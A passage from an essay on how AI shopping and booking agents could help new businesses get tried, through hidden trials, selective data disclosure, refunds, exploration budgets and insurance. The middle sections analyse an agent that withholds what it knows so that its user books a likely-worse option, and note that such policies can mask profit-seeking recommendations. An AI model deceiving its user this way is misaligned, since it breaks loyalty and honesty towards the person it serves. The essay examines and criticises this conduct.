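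Shutting out new firms doesn't stop all innovation. If an established caterer adds a new menu, hosts will try it at once because they trust the name. A town could get new food without new caterers, but it would miss the ideas that established firms don't have, or don't want because a new product would compete with one they already sell.

### Would neglect stop anyone from starting?

The largest loss might come from good caterers that never open because their owners expect agents to ignore them. Suppose it costs 3,000 to open a kitchen, and a caterer that proves very good gets 1,000 later bookings at 20 above its usual price. Before opening, the owner knows only that there is a 30% chance of proving very good. If somebody is sure to try the caterer, the owner can expect to earn 0.3 × 20 × 1,000 = 6,000, so opening is worthwhile. If there is only a 40% chance that anyone tries it, that falls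 to 2,400 and the owner stays out.

But the owner can also offer 15 off the first dinner, which is very little compared with the cost of a kitchen. So ordinary caution about short records should deter few good caterers, as long as agents notice discounts and respond sensibly to them. An owner has more reason to stay out if agents never find new businesses, if hosts want to see dozens of good dinners first, or if the incumbent cuts its prices whenever a rival appears.

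There is no direct evidence yet that anyone has decided against starting a business or launching a product because they expected AI agents to overlook it. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists niche providers leaving platforms among the harms of popularity bias, but does not measure this. Chaney and colleagues speculate that recommenders may eventually change what companies produce. Pallais found that good workers missed out on jobs because they lacked a track record, but those workers had already joined the site and applied. The freight simulation had no new entrants.

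Such an effect would also be hard to detect in shopping at the moment. Agents still account for a small part of retail, so new shops can reach customers in many other ways. If fewer new shops opened, rents, interest rates or tariffs would be more likely causes than agents.

Coding is more promising, because agents already write a lot of software. Researchers could compare programming languages in which agents write much of the code with languages in which they write little. For each language, they could measure the share of new libraries that at least ten unrelated projects adopt within a year, and how well those libraries perform against the established ones. This would be better than just counting new libraries, because agents also make libraries much easier to write, so the count could rise even as it became harder for each new library to attract users.

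## Can an agent explore for others and keep faith with its user?

If the new caterer doesn't get its first customers through luck or because its rivals are fully booked, some agent will have to book it on purpose. An agent that knows more than its user can do this without giving the user a reason to ignore its advice. Theorists call this *incentive-compatible exploration*. The agent mixes a few trials into its advice, but keeps them rare enough that following the advice is still each user's best choice given what that user knows.

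### Mixing trials into good advice

Suppose the incumbent's head chef may have left. The incumbent's dinners are worth 80 if she stayed and 40 if she left. The host thinks both are equally likely, but the agent knows which is true because it has heard from last week's hosts. The newcomer's dinners are still worth 55 on average.

Without advice, the host books the incumbent and expects 60. A fully loyal agent books the incumbent when it is worth 80 and the newcomer when the incumbent is worth 40, so the host expects 67.50.

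Now suppose the agent also wants some trials when the incumbent is worth 80. It always suggests the newcomer when the incumbent is worth 40, and does so with probability q when the incumbent is worth 80. A host who hears "book the newcomer" can work out that the incumbent is worth, on average,

(40 + 80q) / (1 + q)

The host should comply if this is no more than 55, so q can be at most 0.6. The host should always comply when the agent suggests the incumbent, because the agent suggests it only when it is worth 80.

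| q | How often the agent suggests the newcomer | What a host who complies expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67.50 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 65 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60 |
| 1 | 100% | 55 |

Slivkins proves that in a case like this, no other way of choosing what to reveal can get more than 80% of hosts to try the newcomer. But at 80%, a host does no better than with no agent, because exploration uses up the whole value of the provider's advice, 7.50 per host.

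The provider can publish its policy and even the value of q. When q is 0.6, three in eight suggestions of the newcomer are trials that the agent expects to leave the host worse off. A host who knows this should still comply. But the agent can't tell a particular host whether the suggestion they received is one of these trials.

### Hiding one trial among many recommendations

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, worked out the best policy for a line of buyers who each choose once between two options. In their example, the first option is worth anything from −1 to 5 and the second anything from −5 to 5, with all values equally likely. If buyers can see all earlier results, the second buyer tries the second option only if the first option turned out to be worth less than 0. That happens one time in six, and otherwise nobody ever tries the second option.

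A recommender that doesn't reveal the first result can do much better. It can send the second buyer to the second option whenever the first is worth less than 1, and the third buyer whenever the first is worth between 1 and about 3.23. The third buyer complies because the suggestion may mean that the second buyer tried the option and it turned out well. The fourth buyer tries the second option in the remaining cases, so the recommender always knows both values after four purchases. Kremer and colleagues prove more generally that the number of buyers who might have to explore stays within a fixed limit, however many buyers follow. Compared with a planner who could give orders, the average loss per buyer shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

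The method works only if buyers believe the incumbent might be worse than the newcomer's average. In the original caterer example, everyone knows the incumbent is worth 70, so the first host the agent asks to try the newcomer will refuse. The next host can work this out and will refuse too.

The method works again if hosts don't know their place in the queue. Suppose 1,001 hosts each think they are equally likely to be anywhere in it. The agent sends one of them, chosen in advance, to the newcomer at the start, and sends the rest there only if that dinner was very good. A host who hears "book the newcomer" is then almost certainly hearing about a proven success, and should expect a dinner worth

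(1 × 55 + 300 × 90) / 301 ≈ 89.88

Before knowing their place in the order, hosts expect about 76 from this agent and 70 from one that never explores. Because 1,000 people share the benefit of one trial, the trial doesn't use up the value of the advice, as it did in the 80-or-40 example. But real hosts can often see that a caterer opened last month and has no reviews, so they know they are early just when the agent's exploring depends on their not knowing.

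*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extends the idea to almost any bandit algorithm by hiding each of the algorithm's trials among many ordinary recommendations. This slows learning by a constant factor, which can be very large if users start out nearly certain that the new option is worse.

A brand-new product has few successes among which a recommender can hide a trial. In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2018) find that the recommender should therefore begin with very few unwarranted recommendations, which they call "spam", and make more as its advice becomes more credible. If no good news arrives, it should eventually stop making them.

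A recommender is also more credible when it does its own research. Suppose a provider employs a taster who recognises a very good caterer 20% of the time and never praises a mediocre one. The provider can then send about 7% of hosts to the newcomer even when the taster found nothing to praise, according to the formula in Che and Hörner's simplest example. If the taster recognises very good caterers 40% of the time, the share rises to about 14%.

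### Whether a personal agent may do this

Mansour and colleagues argue that the method is fair to users because it never lowers anyone's expected benefit. Users can always ignore the recommendation and pick whatever looked best beforehand. In the 80-or-40 example, no host expects less than 60.

That standard is reasonable for a review site but low for a personal agent. A host who delegates a booking expects the agent to use what it knows on the host's behalf, which would yield 67.50. A host who gets 60 is no worse off than with no agent, but is 7.50 worse off than with a loyal one.

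Withholding information also makes the agent awkward to talk to. When the incumbent is worth 80 and the agent suggests the newcomer, the host might ask which dinner the agent expects to be better. If the agent answers truthfully, the host books the incumbent. The agent could prevent this by never comparing caterers for anyone, but few people would want such an agent.

Some services already explore in this way. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of the navigation service Waze acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver along a route because it has no information about that route. They add that Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers. But a driver usually loses only a few minutes, and most people probably think of Waze as a shared traffic service rather than something working for them.

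Medical trials are a closer comparison. Mansour and colleagues note that, as far as they know, researchers don't have to tell patients how others in the trial are doing so far, partly because leaks could bias the results. Patients do have to know they are in a trial, though. Under the duty of loyalty, a host would likewise have to at least agree to the scheme before the agent used it.

Delegation also removes the limit that protects the user. The provider keeps q at or below 0.6 only because hosts would otherwise stop complying. Che and Hörner find that when some users follow every recommendation, the best policy for users as a group begins by recommending the new product to everyone. Sceptical users ignore this, and the trusting ones do the exploring. A host who lets an agent book without asking is much like a trusting user. The agent could set q at 1, and the host would then expect 55,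 which is worse than having no agent.

The same method can also serve the recommender's own interests. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025) studies profit-seeking policies that recommend a poorly suited product to some picky consumers. A host who sees only one booking couldn't tell such a policy from exploration for the public good.

Hidden trials therefore seem acceptable in a personal agent only if users joined the scheme knowing how often the agent runs them, and can leave. The provider should state how much users lose compared with having a loyal agent, not compared with having no agent.

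### Showing each user part of the record

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues proposed a more open method in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) and revised it in March 2026 to emphasize transparency more. The platform shows buyers real reviews and lets them decide for themselves, but early buyers don't see all the reviews.

In the simplest version, early buyers form many small focus groups. Each buyer sees all the earlier results from their own group and none from the others. In some groups the incumbent happens to do badly, so the next buyer tries the newcomer and the group learns something about it. Later buyers see the results from all the groups. Total regret then grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the number of buyers, so eight times as many buyers means about four times the regret. A more elaborate version with many layers of groups learns about as fast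 as any method can, and still shows each buyer a fair share of the earlier results.

Before anyone knows what earlier buyers will report, the platform decides whose reviews each person will see. It therefore can't pick out flattering reviews, and buyers can take what they see at face value. The platform also doesn't recommend anything, so buyers don't need to work out its reasons for a recommendation.

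An agent could be entirely loyal under this scheme. If the platform gave the agent the same partial record as its user, the agent could honestly book whatever looked best and answer any question about its reasons. But the platform would still withhold information. A host in an early group might book a caterer that another group had already found to be mediocre.

Shopping agents could also break the scheme, which relies on the groups learning separately. One model that serves half the hosts in town could carry results from group to group. Immorlica and colleagues show that their method can tolerate some leaks, such as friends and families sharing what they learn, if the information doesn't spread far. They also acknowledge that people in different groups may notice that they see different ratings for the same option, and suggest putting relatives in the same group.

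Well-known incumbents are a further problem. In simulations by Immorlica and colleagues, focus groups explored acceptably when buyers changed their minds after a few results, but did much worse when buyers held stronger prior beliefs. Even if a platform hides 400 reviews of the incumbent, it can't remove what a model learned about the incumbent's reputation in training.

Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling*, model a recommender that can attach supporting information to its advice and serve users whose tastes it can't observe. The recommender still holds back part of what it knows. But they also assume that users will follow advice even if it leaves them worse off by a small, fixed amount. An agent could ask its user for this tolerance openly.

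### Trying newcomers when options are nearly equal

A host might tell the agent to treat caterers within 2 dollars of each other as equal and to favour the less familiar one. The agent would then have nothing to hide, and no single choice should cost the host more than 2 dollars in expectation.

This rule wouldn't help the caterer in the running example, which is 15 behind the incumbent. To come within 2, a newcomer needs a 56% chance of being very good, because 40 + 50 × 0.56 = 68. Trying such a newcomer adds 0.56 × 20 = 11.20 to the value of each later purchase. Even a host with only one more party to plan would gain from that, so a loyal agent would often try the newcomer anyway, and the rule matters mainly for people who buy once. A newcomer with worse prospects could still qualify by cutting its price enough to close most of the gap.

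The agent should also prefer newcomers it is unsure about. If it knows that a caterer's dinners are worth exactly 68, trying one teaches it nothing. If they could be worth either 90 or 40, one dinner may reveal a new favourite.

The weakness is that the agent decides what counts as nearly equal. If its estimates are often wrong by 10, it can't reliably recognise a difference of 2, and some trials will cost the user much more than it expected. Small losses also add up. If an agent makes 200 purchases a year and gives up 2 on each, its user loses 400, so the rule also needs an annual limit.

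### Purchases that the user can undo

A full refund can turn a trial that costs the user something into one that a loyal agent should make. Suppose the incumbent and the newcomer sell desk lamps with the same values as the dinners. If the newcomer's lamp is mediocre, the user returns it and buys the incumbent's instead. With h as the cost of the delay and the trip to the post office, the user expects

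0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × (70 − h) = 76 − 0.7h

This is more than 70 if h is less than about 8.57. The trial would have cost the user 15 without a refund, but it is now worth making for the user's own sake, and later buyers learn from it for free.

Agents may be able to lower h by filling in the return form and reordering automatically. But the seller then pays for more returns, which a new business with little cash may not be able to afford. Some faults also appear only after the return period ends, so refunds help buyers learn how bright a lamp is but not how long it lasts.

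Some purchases, such as a dinner for guests, can't be returned after they disappoint. If the user agrees, the agent could try unknown options for these only on occasions when a disappointment would hardly matter. The agent should ask about the occasion instead of judging its importance by price, because a cheap cake for a child's birthday may matter more than an expensive lunch for a sales meeting.

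### A budget that the user sets

Users could also decide how much they will pay for exploration. Someone might allow $30 a year, which would cover two trials like the new caterer at an expected cost of $15 each. Once the agent had used up the budget, it would go back to choosing only what seems best for the user.

Recent proposals for such controls come from research on content recommendation, where the aim is to offer the user more variety, not to inform other people. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) lets users set how far a recommender strays from their usual interests. Raising the setting produced less repetitive and more surprising lists, but the system couldn't compete with ordinary recommenders on standard measures of relevance. The paper suggests adding the control to an existing recommender instead of replacing it.

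A single exploration setting for everyone would probably work badly. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that users differ a great deal in how much exploration they can take before it stops helping. Smaller gains from added exploration, or more erratic results, often appeared before overall performance collapsed. An agent could watch for similar signs and suggest a lower budget before the user gave up on exploration.

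Users may also not know what to choose. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that controls are useless to people who don't know which one to adjust. A host would learn very little from a slider marked "exploration." The agent would be clearer if it asked, "May I sometimes book a new business that I expect to be slightly worse, so that other customers can learn from it? I'd spend at most $30 of your money a year on this."

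The agent itself estimates the expected cost of each trial, so it could overspend by being too optimistic about newcomers. This would become clear only over many trials. If an agent charges 15 to the budget for each of 500 similar trials, and the users end up 25 worse off on average, its estimates are too low and it should pay back the difference. To check this, somebody has to judge how good the incumbent's dinners would have been, which is easier when other hosts are booking the incumbent at the same time.

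Voluntary budgets also allow free riding, because a user who sets the budget at zero can still read the results. And volunteers may not be typical. Mansour and colleagues warn that data from people who like to explore will represent only those people. If adventurous eaters do most of the trials, their reviews may make the new caterer look better than a cautious host would find it.

### Paying or insuring the user

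The provider could instead pay the host to accept a trial. Unlike a discount from the seller, this works even when the newcomer has no money. A payment of 15 covers the expected loss, but the host still ends up 15 worse off seven times in ten.

A guarantee would protect the host better. The provider could promise to pay the host 30 if the dinner is mediocre, which would raise its value to the incumbent's 70. The host then gets either 90 or the equivalent of 70, for an expected value of 76. The guarantee costs the provider 0.7 × 30 = 21 on average, or about two cents per host when spread over 1,001 hosts.

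Money can't fully make up for every loss, however. Mansour and colleagues give the examples of a discount on a bad restaurant meal and a payment for a bad result in a medical trial. Kalvit and colleagues call payments "often" infeasible, impractical or unethical, which is a good reason to limit them to purchases where the buyer mostly risks money. Even then, a guarantee invites false complaints, as a seller's refund does, and the people whom payments attract may not write representative reviews.

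A provider can also get more exploration from the same payments by combining them with private information. Kremer and colleagues find that a recommender with some money should spend all of it on the first user it asks to explore. Later users need no payment because the recommendation they receive might already reflect that user's experience. This saves money, but the provider must again withhold information. A provider that wants its agents to answer every question truthfully should expect to pay for more of its trials.

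### Publishing the results

Publishing results undermines hidden trials. If every host can see what the incumbent's recent dinners were worth, the agent has no private knowledge left to persuade anyone with. Trials that the user has agreed to, or that the provider has insured, don't have this problem, so the provider can publish their results at once.

Agents could make useful reports much more common. Lucier and colleagues expect AI to make it easier to collect and summarise what customers thought after a purchase. The agent could ask the host two questions the next morning and pass on the answers with the host's permission. It should also record whether the host had volunteered for the trial, been paid or been given a guarantee, so that later agents could allow for any effect on the review.

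Providers should also publish how many trials they ran, how much they expected users to lose, how much users actually lost, and how many of the newcomers had paid the provider for anything. These figures would help outsiders spot paid placement that a provider described as exploration. They wouldn't reveal any one host's purchases, though in a small town the provider might need to combine several months of results.

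The provider's competitors can read the results too, so a small provider may prefer to keep them for its own users.

### Whether users would agree

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people would let a shopping agent try worse-looking options for other people's benefit. The nearest evidence is earlier research, cited in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, in which users who could adjust their recommendations were more satisfied, even when the recommendations became less accurate. But those users were adjusting the system for their own enjoyment, and may be less willing to give something up for strangers.

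*Exploration on Demand* used language models acting as users to test the appeal of its control. The results suggested that people with longer histories on a service might like it, but the paper says tests with real people are still necessary. Simulated users are especially weak evidence here because a model playing a willing user doesn't bear the consequences of a bad choice.

A provider could find out fairly cheaply. It could offer some randomly chosen users a plain request to help newcomers, others the same request with a guarantee, and a third group access to a shared pool of results in return for taking part. It should then measure how many people stay in the scheme after a trial goes wrong. The provider would learn more from this than from how many sign up, because many people may say yes to a friendly question and forget about it.
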